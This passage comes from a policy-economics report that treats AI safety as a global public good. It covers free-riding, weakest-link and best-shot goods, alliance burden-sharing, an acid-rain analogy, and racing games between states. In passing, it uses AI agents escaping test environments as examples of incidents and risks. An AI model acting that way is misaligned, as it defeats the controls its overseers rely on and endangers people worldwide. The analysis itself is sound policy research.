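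Inequality therefore has opposite effects on the two types. If A and B each valued safety at 60, total effort and weakest link would both give 83 percent. With stakes of 100 and 20, safety rises to 90 percent under total effort, because one state can do the work for both, and falls to 50 percent under weakest link, because each has to do its own part. When the states are equal, the best weakest-link equilibrium is what the planner would choose.

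Weakest-link safety tends to fall as more states join. If a third state joins and values safety at 12, total-effort safety stays at 90 percent, but weakest-link safety drops to 17 percent. If the third state values safety at 10 or less, it does nothing, and weakest-link safety drops to zero. As the ability to build dangerous systems spreads, it becomes more likely that at least one builder cares very little about safety.

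The 50 percent in the table is also the best case. Any equal level of effort from zero to 0.69 is an equilibrium, because neither state gains by doing more than the other. If each state expects the other to do nothing, both will do nothing, much like the careless neighbours in the earlier model. Varian shows that this problem disappears if one state moves first and the other can see what it does. The first state chooses an effort of 0.69, knowing that the other will match it.

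With total effort, moving first can have the opposite effect, since a state that visibly does nothing may leave the work to the other. Best-shot goods have a similar weakness. Varian considers it obvious that only the party with the highest ratio will contribute, but this is true only in some cases, including the example. If B valued safety at 80 instead of 20, it would supply 2.08 units if A supplied none. A would then get 87.5 percent safety without contributing, which it would prefer to supplying enough for 90 percent itself. Either state could therefore end up doing the work, and two states with similar stakes may each wait for the other to fund the research.

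Free-riding can also leave the work to the less efficient state. If B's researchers could do a unit of work for 5 instead of 10, A would still do all of it, at twice B's cost, because A's benefit-cost ratio would still be higher. A planner would give all of it to B and get 96 percent safety.

Experiments support the difference between the types. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had players contribute one after another under different rules. As the theory predicts, players free-rode least with a weakest link and most with a best shot. Governments have more at stake than players in an experiment and answer to voters and rivals, so the ranking of the types by free-riding is more likely to carry over to them than the amount of free-riding.

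### Earlier attempts to sort AI safety

AI Impacts (2016), a group that studies the future of AI, made an early attempt to apply Barrett's types. It assumed that governments would lead the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities, and asked what would make such a system safe and beneficial for all of humanity.

The technical problem is to give the system good values and keep it under control. AI Impacts treated a solution as a best-shot good, like a defence against asteroids, which at least one country would probably find worth building alone. It therefore expected a substantial attempt to solve the problem, as long as states weren't racing.

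The political problem is that a government that controls such a system might keep the benefits for its own country or allies. Preventing this is a mutual-restraint good, because every government able to seize the benefits has to refrain. AI Impacts hoped for something like the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945, even when it would have brought a military advantage.

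The forecast about the technical problem depends heavily on governments being in charge, because a best-shot good is supplied only if somebody with a large enough stake supplies it or pays for it. But companies have led AI development, and a company bears only part of the losses that its country would suffer. In the example, state A values safety at 100 and supplies 2.30 units. A company that would bear a tenth of A's losses values safety at 10, and at a cost of 10 a unit it supplies nothing.

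The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum of the literature on collective action and AI. They found that writers had concentrated on AI races, and they grouped the proposed solutions into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the communities involved.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at institutions in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, is the fullest treatment of the question. It compares four international statements from 2024 and finds that each describes a different public good. For scientists who met in Venice, the good was safety measures and ways of verifying them. In the Manhattan Declaration it was scientific knowledge about AI, and in a Chinese report it was the ability to govern AI. A United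 Nations advisory body included several goods, among them knowledge and infrastructure.

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the public good, a world safe from AI accidents and misuse, from the tools that help provide it. A safe world benefits everybody, but the computers and specialists that safety research needs are scarce, and those who have them can refuse to share them. They match parts of the work to three of the types. Shared standards for assessing safety are a total effort, basic safety and monitoring in every country that builds or uses AI are a weakest link, and breakthroughs in making systems reliable are a best shot. They don't analyze individual tasks in detail, and some tasks belong to more than one type.

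### Sorting six safety tasks

| Task | Closest type | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Best shot, partly total effort | Free-riding |
| Incident reporting | Total effort | Free-riding |
| Security of model weights | Weakest link | The least careful holder |
| Screening of DNA orders | Weakest link | The least careful supplier |
| Not deploying a dangerous system | Mutual restraint | The temptation to go ahead |
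| Common test standards | Coordination | Disagreement over which standard to use |

**Alignment research** looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. A method that works is a best-shot good, because other developers can easily copy it once it is published. But much of the research advances in small steps, and partial results from many laboratories add up, as they do for a total-effort good. The incentives are much the same in both cases, since those with the most at stake do the work and the others benefit.

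Nobody knows which approach to AI safety will succeed, so funding several laboratories raises the chance that at least one does. Five independent attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success, have a 67 percent chance of at least one success. If everyone knew which approach would succeed, funding a second team would be a waste.

Once a safety method has been found, each developer still has to build it into its own systems. If a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, adoption is a weakest-link good, even though discovery is a best-shot good. Polio is similar, because one successful vaccine could serve every country, but eradication requires every country to stop transmission. A state that pays for half the world's alignment research can still suffer a catastrophe if one foreign developer doesn't use the resulting method because it is too expensive.

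**Incident reporting** is mostly a total-effort good. One report of an agent leaving its test environment may look like bad luck, but fifty from different developers can reveal a common cause. Each report adds to what everyone knows, and a developer that reports nothing can still learn from the others. Reporting also does some damage to the developer's reputation, so free-riding is tempting. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that countries start by agreeing on what counts as an incident, so that they can combine their records.

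An urgent warning works differently, because only someone who knows about the danger can give it. During the SARS outbreak, Chinese authorities kept the disease secret, and it spread around the world within weeks. The international health rules of the time required reports of only three diseases (plague, cholera and yellow fever), so China had not broken them. Reports from other countries could not have replaced the missing warning. Australia was in a similar position during the months when only OpenAI knew about the breach of its websites.

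**Security of model weights** is a weakest-link good among those who hold equally dangerous models. If five laboratories have such models, a thief will target the one with the weakest security. Better security at the other four doesn't help once the thief has a copy. But this applies only when the models are similar. A laboratory whose best model is two years old could leave its weights unprotected without giving away much that criminals can't already download.

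Some of the incentives are better than for other weakest-link tasks, because a developer whose weights are stolen also loses a valuable product. The weak link is therefore likely to be a developer that has a dangerous model but would lose little if it were stolen. Once a developer publishes its weights, other developers' security can no longer keep that level of ability from spreading. Open-weight models have been matching closed ones after about half a year, so good security mainly delays that spread.

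Varian's model also covers contests with an attacker. If security takes the defender little effort relative to what is at stake, and a break-in takes the attacker a lot of effort relative to what it would gain, the attacker gives up and moderate security is enough. In the reverse case, the defender has to do everything it can and still faces attacks. A laboratory that only has to deter ordinary criminals may be in the first position, but one that a foreign intelligence service wants to steal from is probably in the second.

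**Screening of DNA orders** is a safeguard against people who use AI to design a biological weapon. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and those companies can check each order for dangerous sequences. If nine of ten suppliers check, a determined buyer can still find the tenth. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same category, because a pathogen released in any country threatens the rest. Barrett also expects countries to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines, because no country can rely on the others to stop an attack.

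Careful suppliers still do some good when one is careless. A buyer who doesn't know which supplier is careless may get caught on the first attempt, and one who has to search takes longer and leaves more traces. Screening is therefore closer to a total-effort good against impulsive or ignorant buyers. It is a weakest-link good against patient and knowledgeable buyers, who are also more dangerous.

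**Not deploying a dangerous system** is a mutual-restraint good. The safety lasts only while every party that could deploy such a system refrains. This resembles a weakest-link good, but the remedy differs. A country that guards its model weights badly may lack money or skill, which others can supply, but one that deploys a dangerous system usually wants what the system can do, and advice won't change that. In Barrett's scheme, mutual restraint therefore needs no cost sharing, but agreements on it are hard to enforce.

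Restraint requires fewer parties than other tasks do, because a country that can't build or obtain the system has nothing to refrain from. At the frontier, only developers in two countries have to refrain, but more countries reach any given level of ability each year. Restraint is therefore easiest to arrange early, when few can break it, although the evidence of danger is also weakest then.

**Common test standards** are a coordination good as long as they concern only how to measure. If most countries test AI models' hacking ability the same way, another country gains by using that test too, because it can compare its results and rely on tests done elsewhere. International aviation works like this, since nobody gains by being the only one to speak a different language. Pilots on international flights have to speak English or the local language, and controllers have to speak both, so they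 always have a language in common.

Countries may still disagree about which standard to choose, since a given test will be cheaper for some or make them look better. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies often use international standard-setting to advance their own interests. A poor standard can also survive because everyone already uses it. Barrett gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which some economists consider worse than the alternatives.

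Blomquist and colleagues instead classify shared assessment standards as a total effort good. They are right about writing good tests, since many experts can contribute. They also worry that developers will move abroad, but that concern applies to standards that demand a costly level of safety. A government can agree to measure safety the same way as others without agreeing to spend as much on it, which is much harder.

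### Safety knowledge that a state can withhold

The inventor of a safety method can keep it secret, patent it or share it only with allies. That makes the method a club good rather than a public good, because members can share it without using it up, but outsiders can't get it. Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks and academic journals as examples of club goods.

Ho and colleagues would apply this to an international safety research project. It would publish whatever the world needs for safety, but members could jointly own its commercially valuable results or license them cheaply. States would then have a reason to join instead of waiting for the published findings.

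The objection is correct that a state can withhold safety knowledge, but wrong about the protection that knowledge gives, because the state withholding it still suffers damage from abroad. In this report's first example, B's industry causes $4 billion of damage a year in A. If A has a cheap method that would halve this damage, keeping it from B costs A $2 billion a year. Withholding the method makes sense for A only if secrecy is worth more than that, for instance because customers will pay extra for safer systems.

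Defensive tools are closer to true club goods. Early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview was an example, although outsiders also benefited from the repairs it made possible.

### Safety work that also makes AI more capable

Sharing a safety method can harm a state's interests even when it wants its rival's AI to be safe. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Developers use it to make models better behaved, but it also makes them more useful. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish the worry that joint research on such methods might advance the abilities of AI everywhere from the worry that it might help a rival catch up with the leader. Cooperation could also expose secrets or let a partner plant a hidden weakness in a shared system.

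Now suppose that sharing the method with B would still save A $2 billion a year in damage from B's industry, but would also strengthen that industry in ways that cost A $3 billion. A will keep the method to itself. This isn't free-riding, because A has already paid for the research and could share it for almost nothing. More money for safety research wouldn't solve the problem, and might produce more methods that A is unwilling to share.

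Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox". They think alignment research and reliability improvements are hard to separate from capability progress, but that incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content are easier to separate. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers present ordinary capability improvements as safety work. A government that funds safety research without checking for this could end up subsidising the race it wants to slow.

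Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rivals might cooperate. They judged verification and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and joint evaluation of models. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. A method for checking such claims is unlikely to improve anybody's models, although inspectors in a data center might learn about its hardware and security. Shared protocols mostly record what all sides already know.

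Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best performance out of a model, and their techniques can also improve the product. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some models. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge can also reveal what a government knows about its own weaknesses. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less of this risk.

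This ranking considers only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits, so the work that is safest to share may not make the world much safer. A common definition of an incident, for example, reveals little sensitive information but won't keep a powerful system under control.

Rivals have, however, shared technical safety information. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons, and an accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share information about aviation safety, and argues that some advances in AI safety likewise offer little competitive advantage.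 The overlap is therefore a reason to choose shared projects carefully, and it is most serious for alignment research, where one discovery could help the most people.

### What the label can hide

Not everything that people call AI safety is a public good. Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, since many people don't want such bans. To count as a public good, an outcome must be one that nearly everyone wants, and a moral theory's recommendation isn't enough. A world without engineered pandemics passes this test. Rules about what a chatbot may say on religion or politics don't, because some governments see them as safety measures and others see them as censorship. A state that refuses to adopt such rules isn't free-riding, because it doesn't want what the others are providing.

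The label can also blur responsibility. Blomquist and colleagues worry that if AI safety is everyone's concern, the few companies and states that build frontier systems will feel less pressure to act. Companies might also invest less in safety research if everybody expects them to give the results away. Developing countries object that uniform rules would burden them with addressing a danger they did little to create and would slow their own use of AI. Climate negotiators answered a similar complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share the task, but not equally.

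Sorting the tasks by who can do them removes much of this difficulty, because "public good" describes who benefits, not who should act. Only the developers that hold a dangerous model can guard its weights, and only those able to deploy it can withhold it. Kenya can't do either for a company in San Francisco, but it can make sure that any DNA supplier on its territory checks orders, and its effort on that task matters as much as that of the United States.

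## Who would free-ride on whom when states are unequal

Inequality between states can make a public good more likely to be supplied. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In some groups, which he called privileged, one member gains so much from the good that it would pay the whole cost alone. Suppose a research programme costs $6 billion a year and prevents expected damage of $10 billion in one large state and $1 billion in each of ten small ones. The large state gains $4 billion even if it pays alone, so it funds the programme, and the small states together avoid $10 billion in expected damage without contributing.

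Smaller countries could plausibly free-ride on the United States for some AI safety work, as this view holds. But where the large state's own industry is the danger, the large state would be free-riding on the smaller ones.

### When the largest member pays

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser applied the idea to countries that face a common enemy. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, whose forces protect both. Each buys defence until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that country.

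Suppose Big Atlantis would buy 10 units on its own and Little Atlantis would buy 4. As allies they would have 14 if neither changed its plans, so each has a reason to cut back. They stop adjusting when Big Atlantis supplies 10 units and Little Atlantis supplies none. The ally with the larger stake supplies everything, as state A did in the earlier total-effort example.

The alliance then has less defence than would be best for the two together. Real allies rarely spend nothing on defence, because a country that gets free defence is in effect richer and may spend part of the saving on more defence.

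Big Atlantis also cannot easily bargain with Little Atlantis to make it contribute more. Threatening to withdraw its forces would put at risk what Big Atlantis values most, and even if the threat worked, it would gain only the small contribution that Little Atlantis can make.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on NATO's figures for 1964. The United States, with by far the largest economy of the 14 members they compared, spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence. Denmark spent 3.3 percent and Luxembourg, the smallest, 1.7 percent. The correlation between members' rank in size and their rank in the share they spent was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. That is a moderate relationship in a small sample, and later research found little sign of it in NATO between 1967 and the early 2000s.

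Portugal is the most useful exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 percent, the second-highest share, while fighting an independence movement in Angola. Forces that a country raises for its own purposes can also strengthen its alliance. Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that allies who distrust each other may contribute more than friendly ones, because each wants its own army. Similarly, a government that pays experts to examine foreign AI models because it distrusts the developers could produce safety knowledge that others can use.

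Alignment research resembles NATO's defence fairly closely, but restraining dangerous development does not, because NATO's largest member protected the others from an outside enemy, whereas most of the danger from AI comes from the two largest AI states themselves.

### Upstream and downstream states

Uruguay has no company that builds frontier AI, so it has no frontier model to withhold, no weights to guard and no training run to slow down. It would be wrong to call Uruguay a free rider on these tasks, because it has no share of them to leave to others.

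The Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler modelled this kind of relationship in his "acid rain game" of 1989. Power stations emit sulphur, and the wind carries some of it to other countries, where it falls as acid rain. Each government decides how far to cut its own emissions. The first cuts are cheap and later ones cost more. A government that considers only its own country keeps cutting until the last step costs as much as the harm it avoids at home, and ignores the harm avoided abroad.

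Let *D* be the harm that one further step prevents worldwide and *a* the share of that harm that would have fallen on the source state. The source state stops when the next step costs more than *aD*, even though the world would benefit from any step that costs less than *D*.

The same reasoning applies to a state with a frontier AI industry. Suppose each further safety measure prevents $10 billion of expected damage a year, of which 30 percent, or $3 billion, would fall at home. The first measure costs $0.5 billion a year, and each one after that costs $1 billion more than the last. The third costs $2.5 billion, less than the $3 billion it saves at home. The fourth costs $3.5 billion, so the state stops at three. A planner who counted everyone's losses would stop at ten, because the tenth costs $9.5 billion and the eleventh $10.5 billion.

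| Billions of dollars a year | Three measures | Ten measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the source state | 4.5 | 50 |
| Damage prevented at home | 9 | 30 |
| Damage prevented abroad | 21 | 70 |
| Net result for the source state | +4.5 | −20 |
| Net result for the world | +25.5 | +50 |

The source state isn't idle. It buys three measures, and other countries get more of the benefit than it does. But $70 billion of preventable damage remains, and $49 billion of that falls on states that have no measures of their own to take. Going from three measures to ten would leave the source state $24.5 billion worse off, so it needs some reason beyond its own safety to do it. (Payments from the receiving states are one possibility.)

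The size of the shortfall depends on the costs as well as on *a*. If the fourth measure cost $12 billion instead of $3.5 billion, the planner would also stop at three, even after counting the harm abroad.

A home share of 30 percent is realistic for sulphur. *Optimal acid rain abatement policy in Europe* (Halkos and Hutton, 1994) reports that Britain's power plants and industrial boilers emitted 1,436 thousand tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1990, of which 477 thousand tonnes, or 33 percent, fell on Britain. The rest fell on neighbouring countries or the sea, or couldn't be traced. Britain received even more, 543 thousand tonnes, from its neighbours, so it was both a source state and a receiving state. The home share for AI is unknown, but 30 percent is close to the quarter in the earlier pandemic example.

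The pollution studies have a weakness that would be worse for AI. Monitoring stations can measure where sulphur falls, but nobody could directly measure how much each country minded it, so Halkos and Hutton assumed that every government was already cutting emissions as far as the model predicts and worked out the damage from that. Their figures can't show whether governments behave this way. A government may do less than its own interest requires because it doesn't understand the danger or because its power companies lobby effectively against cuts.

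Kaitala, Maler and Tulkens (1993), in *The acid rain game as a resource allocation process*, applied the model to Finland, Estonia and nearby parts of Russia. They estimated that an extra unit of sulphur did about twenty times as much monetary damage in northern Finland as in Russia's neighbouring Kola region. Cutting emissions was cheapest in Kola and most expensive in northern Finland. Under the best plan for the three countries together, Kola cut its emissions by 76.6 percent and Estonia by 44.2 percent. Northern Finland made no cuts beyond those it would have made alone, because none of its sulphur reached any other region, yet the sulphur falling on it dropped by 26 percent.

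A state without frontier AI is in a position like northern Finland's. Extra cuts there would have helped nobody else, so northern Finland was not free-riding, even though it gained a great deal without making any.

In the model, states that all have emissions to cut do free-ride on each other if damage grows faster than the pollution. A lake, for example, may survive a little acid but die from twice as much. Halkos and Hutton find that when one country cuts its emissions, its neighbour cuts less, because the next unit of acid then does less harm. With the once-only catastrophe discussed earlier, one state's care instead encourages its neighbour's. Whether China or the United States would relax if the other became safer therefore depends partly on which kind of damage each government fears.

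### Does every country depend on the others?

Advocates of international cooperation often say that every country's safety depends on all the others. Whether that is true depends on how the danger is distributed.

Suppose that in a given year one state has a 10 percent chance of causing a worldwide disaster, a second has a 1 percent chance and a third has a 0.1 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of no disaster is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999, or about 89 percent, so the total risk is about 11 percent.

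| Change | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 11.0% |
| The two smaller risks disappear | 10.0% |
| The largest risk falls by half | 6.0% |
| The largest risk disappears | 1.1% |

Halving the leader's risk would lower the overall risk by five percentage points, while perfect safety in both smaller source states would lower it by only one. In this example, most of the world's safety depends on one government and the companies under it.

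The dependence is also uneven. The first state gets 1.1 points of risk from the other two, and its own industry is by far the greatest danger to its people. The third state gets 10.9 points from abroad and causes only 0.1 itself. The word "every" is literally correct, since even the leader would be a little safer if the others were careful, but it leaves out a tenfold difference in how much the states depend on each other.

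Frontier AI currently has two leaders, the United States and China. If each carried a risk of 10 percent, the total would be 19 percent, and each would face as much danger from the other as from itself. The two would then depend on each other, and every other state would depend on both.

This would change if many more states posed risks of their own. Eleven states with a risk of 1 percent each would together exceed a leader's 10 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it would take 106 states, more than half the countries in the world. As the ability to build dangerous systems spreads, persuading one or two governments achieves less, and the claim about "every" country becomes more accurate.

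The calculation treats the risks as independent, but the risk from a small state may come from a model that somebody there downloaded or stole from a leader. The leader's precautions would then reduce that risk too, and the world would depend on the leaders even more than the table suggests. Open-weight models make this likely for abilities the leaders already have. But precautions elsewhere can't solve the problem of a country that develops a dangerous system entirely on its own.

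### Who pays for safety now

The testing of frontier AI models has followed something close to the opposite of the Big and Little Atlantis pattern. Under that pattern, the American government would run the largest public safety institute and middle-sized countries would rely on its findings.

Britain has no developer to match the American leaders, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-documented government institute. The British science and technology department budgeted £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to continue its existing work (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread evenly over those four years, that would raise the yearly budget by half, to £90 million.

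The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and gets access to leading models before their release. It also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion and gives out over £15 million in research grants.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, is in a weaker position. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny and without a permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. In June, a House of Representatives committee had advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The EU's AI Office has about 40 people working on AI safety, which is also fewer than the British institute's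 technical staff.

Many people outside Britain use AI safety work that British taxpayers fund. Britain's AI Security Institute informs allied governments about new AI abilities and risks, and works with AI companies on the safety of their models. Anyone can download many of its testing tools, including Inspect. The institute also publishes free comparisons of models. If states free-ride on any country's testing, they free-ride on Britain's, and the United States is one of the beneficiaries, since most of the companies whose models the institute helps make safer are American.

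However, Britain has selfish reasons to fund AISI. A receiving state that tests a model before its release learns early what its hospitals and banks will soon face. Like Portugal's army, the institute serves a national purpose and also helps other countries. Most of the money in the October package went to direct protection: £165 million for detecting and countering biological threats, £60 million for cyber defences that use AI agents and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in important systems. Together these sums are nearly two and a half times the addition to AISI's budget. Some of this spending will benefit other countries too, for example through early detection of a new disease, but the emphasis on direct protection is consistent with a state that can't control the source of a danger and prepares for its arrival.

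These budgets are a poor measure of who pays for safety overall. They leave out what American companies spend on their own models, and only those companies can make many of the necessary changes. A test lowers the risk only if the developer acts on the result. The budgets are also small for the task. Britain's £66 million was less than a fifth of what a single leading training run cost in 2025.

### What middle powers can influence

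A country such as Britain, France or Japan can spend its money and influence on trying to change how the United States and China develop AI, or on preparing for the results. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers can't steer frontier development and damage their own interests by trying.

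Leicht's case rests largely on American power. A developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask its own government to retaliate, for instance with tariffs. Laws that use a large market to change how foreign companies behave also work best the first time, when few politicians are paying attention. The EU's data protection law benefited from that inattention, but AI is now a prominent issue and Washington closely watches foreign regulation of its companies. Leicht considers United Nations declarations even less effective, because the UN cannot act against a major state's wishes.

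Leicht recommends that middle powers defend themselves against misuse, pay for technologies that favour defenders, and protect their economies. If a frightened European government can't regulate the models, as an American one might, it has to pay for defences, which also benefit its neighbours. Rich countries with unprepared governments may be the first to suffer serious misuse, since criminals look for victims who have money and poor protection.

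The European Union is the main test of whether a market gives a state influence. Leicht considered strong enforcement of the AI Act unrealistic if its rules ever became a real burden. The European Commission has made requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and is preparing investigations, which is more than a purely symbolic law would produce. But it hasn't yet fined a frontier developer under the Act or made one change how it trains a model, so Leicht's prediction is untested. Malaysia and Indonesia got commitments from X over Grok's images, but X could restrict that feature cheaply. A demand to delay a valuable new model would meet much more resistance.

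Some middle powers also control things that AI developers can't do without. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and no other company can replace them. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht accepts that the Netherlands or the EU could restrict their export to slow AI down, but calls this a desperation move against Europe's own economic interest. The dispute is over whether a government would ever do this and what it would gain. A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would ruin the country making it, unless that country has little left to lose.

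A third possible source of influence is a coalition that builds frontier AI itself. Abecassis and colleagues think this is feasible and would give its members more influence over global rules. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The EU also plans five large computing sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each.

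Leicht is more pessimistic about such a project. In a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that it would take about $500 billion over four years and 3 million of Nvidia's newest chips, six times the number planned for the five European sites. Every six months of delay would add about $100 billion. A group of rich democracies could afford it, and Leicht calls it the only real protection if the frontier matters as much as some people expect. But the project would need American chips and, at first, American AI systems to write its code. The US government could withhold both, and finance ministries would have to borrow for a venture with no clear customers. Leicht therefore expects that it won't happen.

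The coalition would also add risk by becoming a new source state. Suppose one leader carries a yearly risk of 10 percent and the coalition adds an independent 5 percent, bringing the total to 14.5 percent. To offset its own risk, the coalition would have to use its new influence to bring the leader's down to about 5.3 percent. The coalition might well be more careful than the leader, but the bargain is worse for safety than it looks if its main result is a third competitor. Leicht regards this worry as a bad reason to oppose European development, mainly because acting on it would require countries to put a global aim above their own interests.

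That complaint is essentially a free-rider argument. Suppose a disaster would cost each of 20 receiving states $1,000 billion, and the yearly risk is 11 percent, as in the three-state example, so each state expects to lose $110 billion a year. A government can spend a fixed sum either on preparations that reduce its damage by a tenth, saving it $11 billion, or on a campaign with a 5 percent chance of halving the leader's risk. Success would save it about $50 billion, so the campaign is worth only $2.5 billion to that state, and it chooses to prepare. But success would save each of the other 19 states just as much, so the campaign is worth $50 billion to all 20 together, compared with $11 billion for one state's preparations.

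So receiving states can free-ride after all, by relying on each other's diplomacy. Each would like another state to confront Washington or Beijing and face the retaliation. In this example, Leicht's advice serves each country's own interest, but the group is worse off if they all follow it.

A campaign would be worthwhile for a single state only if its chance of success were above about 22 percent. Leicht thinks the true chance is close to zero, and below about 1.1 percent, preparing would be better even for the group. The case for leverage requires only a chance above that and a way for states to share the burden. The evidence so far is too weak to distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent one, which is why well-informed people still disagree. A state can also campaign and prepare at the same time, as Britain does, although Leicht warns that the safety movement has limited people,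 money and credibility.

### Risk without a say

States outside the frontier have a complaint of their own. In the interview with Reed, Leicht says that by default they "capture all the risk" from AI and little of its benefit. A source state can at least weigh the risk against the benefit. Its companies earn the profits, its treasury taxes them, and its voters can remove a reckless government. If AI puts many people out of work, the United States can tax its developers to support them. Leicht points out that most other countries can't do this as easily because the profits arise elsewhere.

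In the three-state example, the state with the smallest industry faces about a hundred times as much risk from abroad as it causes, and it has no say in how much the others create. Someone in Montevideo who has never used a chatbot is as exposed to an engineered pandemic as an engineer in San Francisco who rejected a safety measure to save time.

The usual reply is that these countries benefit too, and they do. Their residents choose to use American and Chinese systems, download free models and may one day receive medicines that AI helped to discover, so "all the risk" is an exaggeration. But someone who chooses to use an AI service does not thereby consent to what other people do with it, let alone to a model escaping from a test on another continent. And even a country that gains overall could have gained more if the source state had taken the measures it skipped because the harm they would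 have prevented was abroad.

A stronger objection is that Americans also have a claim to govern themselves. Leicht says that using foreign laws and treaties to constrain American companies looks like an attempt to bypass American voters, who will rightly take offence. This objection is fair for domestic questions, such as what a chatbot may say or how the country taxes its companies, but it is much weaker for damage abroad. A state's right to run its own affairs has never obviously included a right to let its factories poison a neighbouring country's lakes, and American voters are only some of the people an AI disaster would hurt.

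Despite this complaint, a receiving state with no model to restrain still has tasks of its own, such as screening DNA orders. If it neglects them because it expects others to do the work, it is free-riding in the ordinary sense. But it can fairly refuse an equal share of the burden of addressing a danger that it neither creates nor controls.

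## Whether states are free-riding or racing

A state that free-rides leaves safety to others, while a state that races gives up safety to compete with a rival. Both skip precautions that would make everyone better off, so they can look the same from outside.

The cost of precautions can help distinguish free-riding from racing. Suppose they cost state A $3 billion a year and prevent $4 billion of damage at home and another $4 billion in state B. A free rider would pay for them, because it gains $1 billion even if it ignores the benefit to B. Now suppose B faces the same choice, and skipping precautions while B takes them also puts A ahead, which is worth $6 billion to A and costs B the same amount. A then gains $9 billion by skipping them ($3 billion saved and $6 billion from being ahead) and suffers only $4 billion in damage. B has the same incentive, so both skip precautions, neither gets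 ahead, and each suffers $8 billion in damage instead of paying $3 billion to prevent it. A government that rejects precautions worth their cost to its own people is therefore not free-riding, but it may be racing.

Two thought experiments separate the motives further. If being ahead were worth nothing, this racer would take the precautions, but the free rider in the first two-state example would still refuse to spend $6 billion on them. If each state instead had to pay for all the damage it caused, at home and abroad, the free rider would take the precautions, because paying for the damage would cost it $8 billion. The racer would still skip them, because it would gain $9 billion and pay $8 billion.

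In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) ran both experiments on a model of three competing laboratories. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three (the spillover), and arriving first improves a laboratory's chance of a commercial prize. When the laboratories race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, with about a 4 percent chance. Removing the prize first closes more than 90 percent of that gap. The prize accounts for less of the gap if the spillover is removed first, and its average share over both orders is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, that average falls to 44 percent.

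The order matters because the two motives reinforce each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same prize. But Gan's percentages don't measure how much real laboratories race. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the prize's appeal so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed.

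In public debate, the usual objection to restraint is that rivals would pull ahead, rather than the free rider's objection that restraint is burdensome. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

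### Three games

A racer may still hold back if it expects its rival to do so. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. If both choose restraint, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. If both race, neither gets ahead. Racing also creates a risk of disaster that hurts both states equally, and only the size of that risk differs between the three games below.

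In the **prisoner's dilemma**, the first state to race causes each state an expected loss of 4, and the second adds 2.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A 0, B 0 | A −10, B 2 |
| **A races** | A 2, B −10 | A −6, B −6 |

A does better by racing, both if B doesn't race (2 instead of 0) and if B does (−6 instead of −10). The same is true for B, so both race and end up at −6.

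In the **trust game**, the first state to race causes an expected loss of 10, and the second adds 4.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A 0, B 0 | A −16, B −4 |
| **A races** | A −4, B −16 | A −14, B −14 |

A now does best by copying B. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and fear alone can lead to the worse one.

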